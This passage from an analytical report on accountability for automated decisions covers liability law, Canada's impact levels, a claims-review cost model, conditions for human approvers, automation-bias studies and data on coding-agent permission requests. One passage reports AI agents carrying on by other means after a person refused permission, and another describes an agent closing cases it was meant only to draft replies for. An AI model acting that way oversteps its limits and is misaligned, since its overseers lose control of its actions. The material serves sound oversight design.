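| AI Act Articles 14 and 26 (EU, from December 2027 or August 2028) | High-risk systems need overseers with the power to intervene; two people must confirm a biometric match | Who compensates the victim; approver or monitoring team in most other cases |
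| Vicarious liability (England) | The employer answers for staff who misuse AI | Harm that involves no employee's wrong |
| Non-delegable duty (England) | A hospital can't blame the developer of a bought tool | Whether it pays when nobody was negligent |
| Negligence (common-law countries) | Careless providers and deployers pay for foreseeable types of harm | How broadly to describe the type; how to prove the breach |
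| Product Liability Directive (EU, products after 9 December 2026) | Manufacturers pay for defects without proof of fault | Financial loss, discrimination and most harm by deployers |
| *Moffatt v Air Canada* (British Columbia) | A company answers for its chatbot's statements | The effect of a clear disclaimer |
| AB 316 (California) | Nobody can plead that the AI acted autonomously | Foreseeability, causation and the split between defendants |
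| AI Agent Accountability Act (US, proposed) | Nothing yet | Whether Congress passes it, and whose recklessness would count |

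## Choosing who answers and what oversight that requires

Within these legal limits, an organisation still has to decide who will answer for a bad automated decision. The usual pairing gives a ready-made answer, matching the approver, the monitoring team and the organisation to humans in, on and out of the loop. The reasoning behind it is roughly this:

1. It is fair to make someone answer for a harm only if they had the authority, the information and the time to prevent it.
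2. Approvers have these for single decisions at low volume. Monitoring teams have them for patterns and for actions they can interrupt. Organisations have them for the system's design, its deployment and compensation.
3. Someone should answer for every foreseeable harm.
4. So naming who answers limits which forms of oversight the organisation can defend.

An insurer can fairly make its doctors answer for each refusal of care only if they can stop the refusal, can see the grounds for it, and have time to read the file. A doctor must therefore review each refusal before it takes effect, and each doctor must have a manageable number of files. If the insurer can't pay for that many doctors, it has to name someone else to answer for the refusals.

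### Who could have prevented the harm

Researchers who study oversight mostly accept the link between answering for a harm and being able to prevent it. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) argue in *Keeping an Eye on AI* that people can intervene only if they understand the system well enough to see that they should, and control it well enough to do so. They worry most about oversight that gives people only nominal responsibility.

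Linking accountability to the ability to prevent harm is too strict as a general rule, though. An employer pays for the harm a careless employee causes even if it had no chance to prevent the carelessness, and few people think that unfair. The rule works for blame and sanctions, but the duty to compensate needs another basis. The rule also needs an exception for people who are at fault for their own ignorance or haste. A manager who refuses to commission an audit can't later use the excuse that nobody knew the error rate.

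The division of powers among the approver, the monitoring team and the organisation is easier to defend. Darapaneni and colleagues' imaginary reviewer of account freezes has authority but not enough time to use it. Even an approver with enough time can miss a pattern across files, as with the professor's declined meetings.

Designers of software that scores job applicants have great power over how it treats applicants in general but almost none over what happens to a particular one. *Meaningful human involvement*, by the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, says that the people who configure such a model are not meaningfully involved in a candidate's result, because they finish their work long before anyone applies.

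Gaube and colleagues make a similar distinction between *real-time* and *systemic* oversight. A radiologist who corrects an AI-written report for one patient is doing real-time oversight, while an engineer who watches the tool's accuracy across many patients and retrains it to protect future patients is doing systemic oversight. A monitoring team may do either or both, so an organisation that names the team as answerable has to specify which harms the team answers for.

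The demand that someone answer for every foreseeable harm is hard to reject if "answering" includes explaining the harm and paying compensation. A company that expects its program to refuse about 100 valid claims a day can't treat each wrong refusal as bad luck. This argument doesn't cover harms that nobody could have foreseen.

### Four objections

A safety engineer would first work out how dangerous the decision is, then choose the oversight that makes it acceptably safe, and only then ask who can answer for it. This is usually better than starting with who answers, because a board's willingness to answer for the results doesn't justify leaving a dangerous decision to an unmonitored program.

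The argument survives this objection, but it no longer shows that choosing who answers comes first. Once risk has determined the form of oversight, the same fairness rule limits who can take the blame. Eighteen senior practitioners, in fields from banking to defence, gave a similar account in *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (Bosch, Kazman and colleagues, 2026). The paper proposes, as a hypothesis for others to test, that the authority an organisation gives an AI system has to fit its governance and human oversight, and that a mismatch produces either danger or needless friction. This hypothesis is about fit and does not settle which choice comes first.

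Another objection is that the organisation is usually liable whichever form of oversight it uses, as the previous section showed for employers and hospitals. The European Law Institute (ELI), which drafts proposals for European law, would make this a general rule. ELI's *Guiding Principles for Automated Decision in the EU* (2022) treats an automated decision as the decision of whoever operates the system, and the operator can't disown it solely because a machine made it. If the organisation always pays, the pairing doesn't help decide who owes compensation. It can still help decide who is to blame and who can explain the decision, because someone in the claims department can explain a refusal only if someone read the file.

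A fully liable organisation may also want approvers, since it has good reason to hire people to catch errors whenever catching them costs less than paying for them. This is the strongest objection to the argument. The premises imply that whoever takes the blame must have had the power to prevent the harm, but not that everyone else must lack that power. Aggregate responsibility is therefore compatible with every form of oversight, even though people habitually associate it with taking humans out of the loop.

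The last objection is to the demand that someone always answer. Danaher (2022), in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*, argues that we should sometimes welcome a responsibility gap when every option leaves a serious moral claim unmet, as when a hospital has one ventilator and two patients who need it. People cope with such choices by telling themselves that the choice wasn't tragic, by passing it to someone else, or by making it and living with the consequences. Each of these has drawbacks. According to Danaher, handing the choice to a machine can have fewer drawbacks than handing it to another person, but only if we accept that some of the resulting gaps are good.

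This is compatible with much of what the pairing requires. Danaher is concerned more with moral responsibility than with legal liability, according to a review in Jotwell, an online journal about legal scholarship. The family of the patient who didn't get the ventilator could still be owed an explanation, and perhaps money, even if nobody deserved their resentment. Oimann and Tollon, in *Responsibility Gaps and Technology*, think that much of the current dispute about machines comes from a much older question about how much is lost when resentment has no proper target.

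Danaher's argument also covers few of the decisions that organisations automate. Gene Lokken's insurer could afford to keep paying for his care, so it did not face the hospital's choice, although any insurer would find it convenient to present ordinary savings as tragic choices. Responsibility also depends on what people knew. According to a post about autonomous weapons on the Oxford Uehiro Centre's blog, there is no responsibility gap when people knowingly deploy a weapon that will commit war crimes. A gap is most plausible when they didn't know that it could. By the same reasoning, a hospital that knows how its program ranks patients remains responsible for choosing that ranking, even if nobody is to blame for an individual death.

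An organisation also cannot always fill a gap in responsibility by taking the blame itself. In *Moral Responsibility, Technology, and Experiences of the Tragic*, Coeckelbergh (2010) discusses engineering disasters such as the Deepwater Horizon oil spill. He objects to placing full moral responsibility on either individuals or "collectives treated as individuals", because control is incomplete and knowledge uncertain in engineering work. A company can promise to pay for all the harm its system does, but whether it deserves blame for all of it depends on what its people knew and could control.

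### What is left of the pairing

Together, the objections imply minimum requirements. The table shows when each party can fairly be blamed for harm under each form of oversight. The organisation can owe compensation under all of them.

| Who takes the blame | Human in the loop | Human on the loop | Human out of the loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approver | Fair, if each case gets enough time | Unfair, since decisions take effect without anyone's consent | Unfair |
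| Monitoring team | Fair for patterns across the approvals | Fair for what it could have noticed and stopped | Unfair for single decisions |
| Organisation | Fair for bad staffing, targets or design | Fair for the same reasons | Fair for deploying a system it had reason to distrust |

If an organisation makes the approver answerable, it has to keep humans in the loop. If it makes the monitoring team answerable for individual harms, it needs people who can stop a decision before it takes effect. If it makes itself answerable, it doesn't commit to any particular form of oversight, so aggregate responsibility is the easiest promise to make and the least informative about safety.

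Most organisations that face more than one kind of error need more than one of these structures. Approvers are good at catching a mistake in a single file, while a monitoring team that looks at totals can catch a bias that no single file reveals. Approvers also need monitoring, because someone who has begun signing out of habit will find it hard to notice.

Layers of oversight cost money and can make people careless, because the people in each layer may assume that those in another have done the checking. Gaube and colleagues therefore want organisations to assign every oversight task explicitly. An extra layer is worth adding if it catches errors that the existing layers miss. A second approver who reads the same summary on the same screen probably won't catch those errors.

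### Five things to find out about the decision

The choice of oversight depends on how severe an error is, whether anyone can reverse it, how many decisions there are, how fast they take effect, and whether people can see the errors.

Catching an error is worth more when the error is more severe. Four minutes of a reviewer's time is a high price for preventing a $10 mistake but a very low one for preventing a $100,000 mistake.

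If an organisation can fully undo an error, it may be enough to let the decision take effect and correct it when someone complains. The organisation must be able to undo the consequences as well as the decision. A bank can unfreeze an account in seconds, for example, but it can't undo a rent payment the customer missed during the freeze. This approach also depends on people complaining, and by the plaintiffs' figures few of UnitedHealthcare's patients appealed.

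Approvers are less suitable when volume is high, because their cost rises with every case while the time they can give to each tends to shrink. If a system acts within milliseconds, neither approvers nor monitoring teams can step in, and people can only set limits beforehand or deal with the harm afterwards. But organisations can often choose to slow a system down. An insurer gains little by sending a refusal the second its program produces one, and holding refusals for a day gives a monitoring team time to stop the wrong ones.

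Visibility is the easiest of the five to overlook. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (Nirujan, Paudel and Ginde, 2026), a review of 44 studies, points out that a model's accuracy can fall when the incoming data change, while the usual technical measures, such as memory use, stay normal. Other errors stay hidden because of the decision itself, as when a lender rejects an applicant and never learns that they would have repaid the loan. An approver can't stop errors that look like correct decisions, so the organisation needs to track outcomes, and perhaps to approve some randomly chosen borderline applicants to see whether they repay.

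A decision may risk too much harm to leave unreviewed but be made too often for anyone to review properly. Slowing the system down or restricting it to easier cases is then often better than choosing among bad forms of oversight. If errors are severe, irreversible and undetectable until it is too late, neither an approver nor a monitoring team will prevent much harm, and the organisation shouldn't automate the decision.

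### Canada's impact levels

Canada's federal government has tied human involvement to risk since 2019. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* applies to systems that federal institutions use to make or support administrative decisions, such as granting a benefit. According to the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, these include systems that only assist the officer who makes the decision. Before using such a system, a department must complete an assessment that assigns it to one of four levels.

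At Level I, the expected effects are slight, brief and reversible. At Level II, they are moderate, short-term and probably reversible. Under the 2023 text, systems at either level may decide without direct human involvement. Level III covers serious effects that are hard to reverse, and Level IV covers very serious, irreversible ones. At both levels, people must take part at specified points and a human must make the final decision. The Treasury Board must approve a Level IV system before it can operate.

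The Government of Canada amended its Directive on Automated Decision-Making in June 2025, partly to strengthen accountability among senior officials, according to its *Progress on AI in government*. Its draft of the amendments, *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024), still required a human to make the final decision at Levels III and IV. For Levels I and II, it added that humans should take part in quality assurance and be able to override the system. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) gives the same rule for Levels III and IV, but cites the 2023 version of the directive.

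Canada's scheme follows the safety engineer's approach of setting oversight according to risk. It departs from the usual pairing of oversight with who answers, because one senior official, normally the assistant deputy minister in charge of the programme, is responsible for meeting the directive's requirements at every level. At Level III, a human approver makes the final decision, but that official remains responsible.

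Under the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, severe and irreversible harm doesn't trigger human review by itself, a weakness that anyone copying the scoring should fix. The tool has 65 questions about risk, worth up to 169 points, and Level III starts at 51% of the maximum. Questions about impact account for 52 points and the type of decision for another 8. A system with the worst possible answers on both, and no other risk points, would score 60 out of 169, or 36%. That is Level II, where the final decision doesn't need a human. A real system would also score points on other questions.

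The tool also has 41 questions about mitigation, and a department that earns at least 80% of those points gets 15% off its risk score. That reduction would move a system with 98 risk points (58%) down to 49%, and from Level III to Level II. A department that doesn't know the answer to a question is instructed to choose the option with the lowest score, so ignorance can make a system look safer. It would be better to treat an unknown answer as the worst one, and to require a human decision whenever the harm is grave and permanent, whatever the total score.

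*Is This Not Enough?* (Das, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) examines the assessment of a program that sorts visitor visa applications by complexity and automatically approves some applicants' eligibility. The immigration department rated the program Level II. Only officers can refuse an application, and they make the final decision on every one. A person therefore makes the decision where a mistake would hurt the applicant most, which is more protection than Level II requires.

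The officers don't see the program's rules or its analysis of a file. That should protect them from automation bias, but it also means that an officer can explain a refusal but not why the program put an application in one group rather than another. Only the department can explain that. Das and colleagues also read applicants' discussions on Reddit and found that waiting caused harm the assessment hadn't captured. One applicant was expecting a baby in November and wanted her parents there, but officers had already refused them once. The posts are not a representative sample, and they don't show that the program caused any delay. Still, a score based on the final decision can leave out harm that happens while people wait.

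Canada has stricter advice for AI agents. The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Use of Agentic Artificial Intelligence* recommends that a person confirm any action that changes something, such as sending a message or spending money, unless the expected impact is demonstrably low and the action is trivially reversible. It also tells departments to plan who will do this checking, pay for it, and allow for reviewers getting tired. In one of its examples, an agent is meant only to draft replies to the public, but some replies automatically close the case in the ticketing system. During a busy period, clients lose service until employees reopen their cases. The guide recommends denying the agent permission to change a case's status and pausing it if it tries. This safeguard costs nothing extra per case and doesn't depend on staff attention during busy periods.

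### A worked example: 10,000 claims a day

Levels are easy to apply but don't settle how much review is worth buying. For that, an organisation can add the cost of review to the cost of the errors that get through:

total cost = (cases reviewed × hours per case × hourly wage) + (errors × (1 − catch rate) × harm per error)

The *catch rate* is the share of wrong decisions that human review stops. A hypothetical insurer's program decides 10,000 claims a day and gets 1% of them wrong, and each error causes $500 of harm. Without review, the 100 errors cause $50,000 of harm a day.

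Now suppose reviewers earning $40 an hour spend four minutes checking each claim. This takes 667 hours and costs $26,667, so it pays only if they prevent at least that much harm, which requires a catch rate above 53%. The threshold is the same for a single claim, since four minutes of review costs $2.67 and the expected harm per claim is 1% of $500, or $5.

Alternatively, a monitoring team could spend ten minutes on each of the 500 claims that the program holds back as doubtful. If those claims include 70 of the 100 errors and the team recognises 80% of the 70, it stops 56 errors before they take effect.

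| Arrangement | Daily cost of review | Harm that gets through | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No review | $0 | $50,000 | $50,000 |
| Full review, 60% catch rate | $26,667 | $20,000 | $46,667 |
| Full review, 30% catch rate | $26,667 | $35,000 | $61,667 |
| Team checks 500 flagged claims | $3,333 | $22,000 | $25,333 |

At a 30% catch rate, full review is worse than no review at all. Whether full review is worthwhile therefore depends on how often real reviewers catch errors, and the next section covers the measurements. Under these assumptions, though, full review would cost more than the team even if reviewers caught every error, because their wages alone exceed the team's total cost. The team does better because it spends its time on flagged decisions, where errors are concentrated, and it would cover its cost by stopping seven errors a day. That advantage disappears if the flags are no better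 than chance. The calculation also leaves out the cost of delaying the 430 correct decisions that the program flags by mistake.

The cheapest arrangement may also be unlawful or unfair. Nobody looks at the other 9,500 claims, so an organisation covered by GDPR Article 22 would need one of the article's exceptions for any serious decisions among them. The ICO says meaningful human involvement in hiring must extend to every candidate, including those with low scores. The 44 errors that get through each day are a fairness problem too, because they aren't random. If the flags consistently miss a certain kind of claim, the errors will repeatedly harm the same kind of person.

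Full review can become the less expensive option when errors are rare and severe. If one error a day that does $100,000 of harm replaces the 100 small errors, and full review has a 90% chance of catching it, full review costs $36,667 on average ($26,667 in wages and $10,000 of expected harm). The team costs $47,333 if it still has a 56% chance of catching the error. Full review costs less than the team only if it catches more than about 79% of these errors, and the 90% figure is optimistic because people may find it hard to stay alert for one bad claim in 10,000.

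If the insurer can tell in advance which claims could go badly wrong, it can do better than either. Suppose the $100,000 error is always among the 200 largest claims, and approvers spend 20 minutes on each of those claims and catch the error 90% of the time. Their wages come to $2,667 and the expected harm to $10,000, for a total of $12,667.

If the insurer has both problems at once, the 100 small errors and the large one, full review costs $56,667 a day and the monitoring team alone costs $69,333, at the same catch rates of 60% and 90%. Having approvers review the 200 largest claims while the team checks flagged claims among the rest costs $38,000 a day. The combination is cheaper here because the two kinds of error differ in severity and the insurer can tell where each is likely to be.

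### Who bears the loss

All these totals count harm to claimants as if it were the insurer's own cost. For the 100 small errors, an insurer that bears none of that harm would pay nothing with no review, $3,333 for the team or $26,667 for full review, so it would prefer no review. Its incentive to avoid review may be even stronger, because it keeps the money when it wrongly refuses a claim.

The less of the harm an insurer is liable for, the less financial reason it has to prevent it. The team prevents $28,000 of harm for $3,333, so hiring it saves the insurer money once the insurer bears about 12% of the harm. Full review at a 60% catch rate saves money compared with no review only if the insurer bears at least about 89%. If the insurer compensated only people who appealed, and wronged claimants appealed at the 0.2% rate from the UnitedHealthcare case, it would pay for one error every five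 days. Wronged claimants may appeal more often, but their appeal rate would have to rise about sixtyfold, to about 12%, before the team paid for itself.

The legal scholar Guido Calabresi generalised this reasoning in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970). He argued that accident law should aim to minimise the combined cost of accidents and of avoiding them, which is the total the formula adds up. One way is to place the loss on the *cheapest cost avoider*, the party who can prevent the harm at the lowest cost. That party then has a reason to take every precaution that costs less than the harm it prevents, and no reason to spend money on others.

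In the example, the cheapest cost avoider is the insurer or the company that built the program. A claimant can't see how the program works. An approver can catch errors one by one, but only the insurer can decide to flag 500 claims, hold them for a day and hire a team. The company that built the program may be able to prevent errors at a lower cost than the insurer if one correction would remove errors that reviewers now have to find again every day.

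Placing the loss on approvers would work badly even if they were careful. At four minutes a claim, an approver handles 120 claims in an eight-hour day, of which 1.2 are wrong on average. An approver who catches 60% of those errors still lets through about $240 of harm a day while earning $320. Few people would take the job on those terms without much higher pay, and those who did would be tempted to overrule the program whenever a mistake in the claimant's favour cost them nothing. The insurer would still pay for the errors, through higher wages or through claims it shouldn't have paid.

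## Making one person answerable for each decision

Approvers shouldn't have to pay for the errors they miss, but an organisation can still require them to explain each decision and accept blame for a careless one. That is fair only if the organisation has first given them the means to decide well, which requires meeting seven conditions. The order of the conditions matters because time and training don't help an approver who isn't allowed to refuse.

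### What the organisation owes an approver

The organisation starts by defining what the approver answers for, which should be the single decision, judged on the file and the time the approver had. The approver shouldn't answer for the choice of program, the data behind it or the targets managers set, because they control none of these. IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) describes how the accounting firm PwC divided the work in Singapore for a system that drafts sections of internal reports. The specialists who use a draft check that it is accurate and complete. The team that built the system is responsible for its guardrails and any change in the underlying model, and a "use case owner" answers for whether the system suits its purpose.

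A vague definition of the overseer's role can suit the company that built the system. Tschider (2024) writes in *Humans Outside the Loop* that a company may put a person in the loop because the system can't work without one, because the person reduces risk, or because the person absorbs liability that would otherwise reach the company. Defendants in US injury cases have long argued that human error contributed to the harm, and each added overseer gives them another person to blame. Tschider would use legislation to move liability towards the people who design, test and govern the system. A written definition of the overseer's role moves some responsibility to those people within one organisation, but it doesn't bind a court.

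The approver must also be able to refuse without penalty. If naviHealth's staff risked discipline for departing from the program's projections, it would be hard to blame them for following those projections. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) recommends dropping productivity targets that discourage scrutiny and leaving approval to people who don't gain when the output passes.

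AI agents can weaken a refusal because developers design them to look for a different route when someone denies permission. One practitioner interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) refused several requests, saw the agent carry on by other means, and couldn't tell whether it still respected the limit. The approver therefore needs a way to refuse what the agent is trying to do, as well as the step it proposes, and the simplest way is to stop the agent. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026), which tested the software that runs agents' tools and asks people for permission, adds that a stop should cancel every pending permission request, so that a late approval has no effect.

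The third condition is evidence independent of the machine's recommendation. A doctor who sees only a projected length of stay can't check it without the patient's records. Mitchell and colleagues also suggest that approvers write down their own view before they see the program's, so that its answer doesn't anchor theirs. This makes the approver do the whole task, which is too much work for routine files and better suited to severe cases or a random sample.

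Requests from AI agents often fail this condition. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) found that some products ask little more than "Allow this action?", so the user has to guess what they are approving, while others show the raw command, which helps only people who can read it. Even those people may not know everything the command will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of a request to run a setup script. The command is short and looks routine, but a user who approves it authorises whatever code the script contains. Agents also write their own explanations, and can describe a dangerous command in calm terms. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* therefore recommends showing the software's own warning before the agent's words.

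Giving approvers more information doesn't always help. *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* reports an experiment in which people used automated advice more accurately when they could see the reasoning behind it, but a statement of the automation's confidence made no difference. However, some earlier studies found that graded warnings helped people who were doing another task at the same time. IMDA suggests including a confidence score in approval requests, so an organisation that follows this advice should test whether its own approvers use the score. IMDA also warns that the reasoning a language model writes out may not faithfully explain why it acted, which is another reason to give approvers the source documents.

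The organisation then has to cap the workload by cases per session as well as by minutes per case, since attention falls as cases accumulate. It should also decide in advance whether cases will wait when the queue exceeds the cap, or whether managers will add staff or send the program fewer cases. If nobody decides, approvers will spend less time on each case, and the records will still show that a person approved every one.

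Training should cover the specific ways the system goes wrong. X0PA, a recruitment software company whose practice IMDA describes, teaches recruiters that its agents can misread unusual career paths and evaluate candidates less reliably when they have little on record. CSET's *AI Safety and Automation Bias* recommends qualification standards for users, but its study of Airbus and Boeing cockpits found that interfaces contribute to automation bias even in highly trained pilots, so training can't make up for a badly designed interface. Rotation also helps, by having approvers regularly do the task without the system.

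Approvers should also record their reasons. IMDA suggests that organisations require a written justification before a person approves or rejects a high-risk action. If only rejections need a reason, approving becomes the quicker way to clear the queue. A useful reason cites something in the file that the program's summary left out, so people can't paste the same sentence into every case.

Finally, the organisation should promise that if it exceeds the cap, withholds the records or punishes refusals, it won't discipline the approver for the resulting error. The promise shouldn't cover an approver who had the time and the records but didn't use them. An employer can also pay a doctor's legal costs, but it can't stop a medical regulator from asking why the doctor signed. Approvers also need an honest alternative to signing, such as a button marked "not reviewed" that sends the case to someone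 else.

### Approval at 1.2 seconds a case

Cigna's claim reviews, as reported, failed several of these conditions. In March 2023 ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported that Cigna's doctors had refused more than 300,000 claims over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. At that rate the refusals took about 100 hours in total, compared with 20,000 hours if each had taken four minutes.

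Cigna says that PxDx is simple software, without AI, that matches the code for a procedure against the diagnoses for which the insurer covers it. The company says that the software speeds up payment for common, inexpensive tests, and that nobody goes without care because the review takes place after treatment. That timing means a wrong refusal leaves the patient with a bill rather than an untreated illness, but it doesn't show that a doctor judged any particular claim.

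If the matching rule is sound, Cigna could have defended it openly as an automatic rule and answered for its results as an organisation. The patients say they were entitled to a doctor's review, but doctors signed the refusals without reviewing their cases. A federal judge in California allowed part of their lawsuit to proceed in March 2025. They have since sought to make it a class action, and no court has yet decided whether their account is right. If it is, the doctors' approval was nominal, and Cigna could not fairly hold one doctor answerable for a wrong refusal that the doctor had about a second to consider.

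### Where Singapore puts the checkpoints

Version 1.5 of Singapore's framework for AI agents, which IMDA published in May 2026, is guidance rather than law. It asks organisations to require approval at significant checkpoints, of which it names four kinds:

- actions with high stakes, such as editing sensitive data or making a final decision in healthcare or law
- irreversible actions, such as permanently deleting data, sending a message or making a payment
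- unusual behaviour, such as choosing a delivery route twice as long as the median
- limits that users set for themselves, such as approval for purchases above a certain amount

Unusual behaviour is the most interesting of these because it doesn't depend on how much harm the action could do. It sends approvers the cases where they are most likely to find a mistake.

For each checkpoint, IMDA wants a short, clear request that states the risk, rather than a long log. A person can accept or reject a straightforward action, but for a complicated one it may work better to let them edit the agent's plan. If the approval system fails, for example because nobody can reach the approver, the agent's action should be denied by default. The Singapore company whose agent released a fix while the head of engineering was off work had no such rule in its software.

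Tencent's coding agent, CodeBuddy, can read files without asking. A user's permission to edit files lasts for one session, but permission to run a command can be permanent for a project, although the software asks again if a later command looks suspicious. Permanent permission spares people repeated questions, but someone who grants it has approved a rule, and it would be unfair to hold them responsible for each later command as if they had seen it.

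The framework also asks organisations to audit their approvers, and version 1.5 added measures such as response time and the override rate, which is the share of actions that people reject or change. IMDA says that a low override rate may signal rubber-stamping, and that shorter response times may signal automation bias or fatigue. Organisations can also look for reviewers whose decisions differ sharply from the norm.

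IMDA sets no thresholds for these measures, and a worrying result on any of them can have an innocent explanation. For example, approvers may override few decisions because the program is good. Comparing reviewers with their colleagues is the riskiest measure, because if most of a team has stopped reading the cases, the reviewer who stands out may be the one who still reads them. An auditor who finds an outlier should reread that reviewer's cases before correcting them.

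### How many errors approvers catch

Governments required human oversight before they had much evidence that people could provide it. In 2022 the researcher Ben Green surveyed 41 policies on government algorithms and concluded that they rested on an untested assumption that people can oversee such systems effectively. *Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026) quotes Green's harsher finding that these policies create a loophole that lets agencies adopt flawed algorithms and "shirk accountability for any harms that result". Green wanted agencies to show that oversight works before relying on it, and later evidence has mostly strengthened the case for doing so.

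Wilson and colleagues also cite a review by Vaccaro and colleagues of more than 100 studies, which found that people and AI together did worse on average than the better of the two alone. Combining them reduced performance in tasks that involved making decisions but improved it in tasks that involved creating something. It also tended to reduce performance when the AI was better than the people, and to improve it when the AI wasn't.

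This is a demanding comparison, because a person with AI can do better than an unaided person and still do worse than the AI alone. But it is the right one for an organisation that adds an approver to a program that already outperforms its staff, because the alternative is to use the program alone. The review's result is less decisive when errors differ in severity. An approver who makes a few minor decisions worse but prevents one disaster might lower average accuracy and still be worth having.

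In an older experiment, reported in *Automation*, Skitka had 80 students monitor gauges and a map in a simulated cockpit. Half of them had an automated aid that told them when to act. The aid failed to flag six of the 100 events and gave a wrong instruction for six others. The students knew that the aid could make mistakes and that the gauges were always correct.

| | With the aid | Without it |
|---|---|---|
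| Events missed, out of the 6 the aid didn't mention | 2.44 | 0.18 |
| Wrong instructions followed, out of 6 | 3.92 | – |
| Correct responses, out of 100 events | 88.67 | 83.68 |

The students with the aid did better overall but much worse on the events the aid missed. They also followed most of its wrong instructions, even though checking the gauges or the map would have revealed each error. Excessive trust doesn't explain this well, because on average they thought the aid's instructions were right about 82% of the time, when they were right 94% of the time. Warning approvers that a machine makes mistakes may therefore do little. An organisation that looks only at overall accuracy could miss a sharp drop in accuracy on the cases for which it employs approvers.

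The largest recent body of data comes from coding agents, which frequently ask users for permission. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, approve 97% of permission requests. Most of the commands are probably safe, so that figure proves little by itself. Anthropic therefore had a research vendor recruit 1,053 paid professional testers and, once in each session, replace the text of a permission request with a clearly dangerous command, which could not run even if approved. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

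Auto mode, an automated check from Anthropic, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Anthropic published these results to support making auto mode the default, and the testers worked in a test environment, where they had less to lose than on their own projects. Real users might well be more careful, but they would have to be several times more careful to match auto mode.

The testers refused only six commands that the automated check allowed, so using both would have stopped 943 commands, compared with 937 for the check alone. That is a small gain for the attention of 1,053 people. The gain might be larger if the check handled routine requests and people saw only a few difficult ones, but the experiment didn't test this.

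Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This is weaker evidence than the experiment because users chose their own mode, and those who chose manual approval may have been doing different work.

Many users respond to constant approval requests by approving commands in advance or switching approval off. As of June 2026, 49.5% of people using Claude Code from the command line had written a rule that approved some commands in advance, and Anthropic found that many of these rules were broad enough to allow almost anything. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that new users let the agent run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, and that experienced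 users do so more often. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* examined 290 reports of agents causing problems with files and found that missing or inadequate user review had contributed to 105. In 80 of them the user had switched approval off, and in 31 the request hadn't shown what the command would do.

*Let the Agent Do It?* warns against reading repeated approval as growing trust in a good tool, since it may also come from habit, tiredness or the pressure to deliver. This matters to anyone who uses past approvals to justify giving an agent more freedom.

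### Losing the skill that approval needs

Mitchell and colleagues think the damage goes beyond tired attention. They argue that "oversight degrades the overseer", because a person who supervises a task gets less practice at it than a person who does it. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this in 1983 as an irony of automation. The more a system handles by itself, the less prepared its operator is for the rare cases it can't handle, when the operator matters most.

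They also describe how the problem could reinforce itself. Developers often train models on people's reactions. If tired approvers accept plans for being confidently worded and easy to skim, and developers count those approvals as success, training will favour such plans and give later approvers even less reason to slow down.

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* is a position paper and reports no new data. Its evidence of lost skill comes from research on earlier automation, people's own accounts, and early studies, such as one that found reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model. None of it comes from following approvers for a year to see whether their skill declines. The argument is plausible, but the size of the effect is unknown.

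Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will adapt to agents as they adapted to search engines. They reply that people judge the documents a search engine returns, but with an agent they have to authorise an action partway through a long plan. This difference is real, but it shows that adapting will be harder, not that people can't do it.

The right remedy for an organisation depends on whether its approvers are affected by habit or fatigue, or have lost a skill. The fall from 17% to 5% among Anthropic's testers happened within a single session, so it probably reflects habit or fatigue, and shorter sessions might reverse much of it. Breaks won't restore a lost skill. To regain it, approvers need to regularly decide cases from start to finish without the program, and somebody has to pay for that slower work.

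### Whether answerability makes people check

Organisations often hope that naming someone as accountable will make them careful. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick published the best-known test of this in 2000, using the same kind of simulated flight task. Participants who had to answer for their overall performance, or for the accuracy of their decisions, showed less automation bias. They missed fewer events that the automated aid did not report and followed fewer of its wrong instructions.

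The improvement came when people had to answer for getting things right. An insurer that makes its doctors answer for how many files they close shouldn't expect the same improvement, and could easily get the opposite effect.

The result is less certain for professionals. In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues tested experienced pilots in simulated flights and found that imposing accountability on them made no significant difference. Pilots who said they felt accountable did check the automation more. Careful people may be more likely both to feel accountable and to check their instruments, in which case the feeling doesn't cause the checking. Alternatively, because pilots share their passengers' danger, they may already feel so accountable that an experimenter can't add much.

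Later studies have been small. *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid’s Reliability Affect Human Performance* gave 52 students a simulated combat task with an aid that was right either 60% or 80% of the time. The less reliable aid led to more errors only among students who had not been made accountable. In *Can Accountability be Instilled, in the Absence of an Authority Figure*, Wilkins (2019) had 40 participants play a computer game with an automated partner and no supervisor present. Wilkins told half of them that an interview would follow and the others that nobody was collecting data. The two groups shared resources differently and got different scores, but they didn't differ significantly in how prepared they felt to justify their decisions.

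Wilkins found only two earlier published studies of accountability in work with automation, and nothing on how long the effect lasts. For anyone setting up an approval process, the missing evidence on duration is the largest gap, because a coming interview can keep a student alert for an hour but an approver has to stay alert for years. *Check the box!*, a study of AI in hiring, gives one reason to expect the effect to fade. People feel less responsible for a task they share with a machine, much as they do when they share it with colleagues.

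The organisation can tell approvers beforehand that they will have to justify some of their decisions, chosen at random, and that the questions will be about accuracy. The evidence supports this more modest step rather than giving an approver an accountable title. A review that Wilkins cites found that accountability between people mostly works best when they learn of it before deciding and don't know the audience. An approver who knows that the auditor likes refusals will refuse more often.

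### Few cases and good evidence

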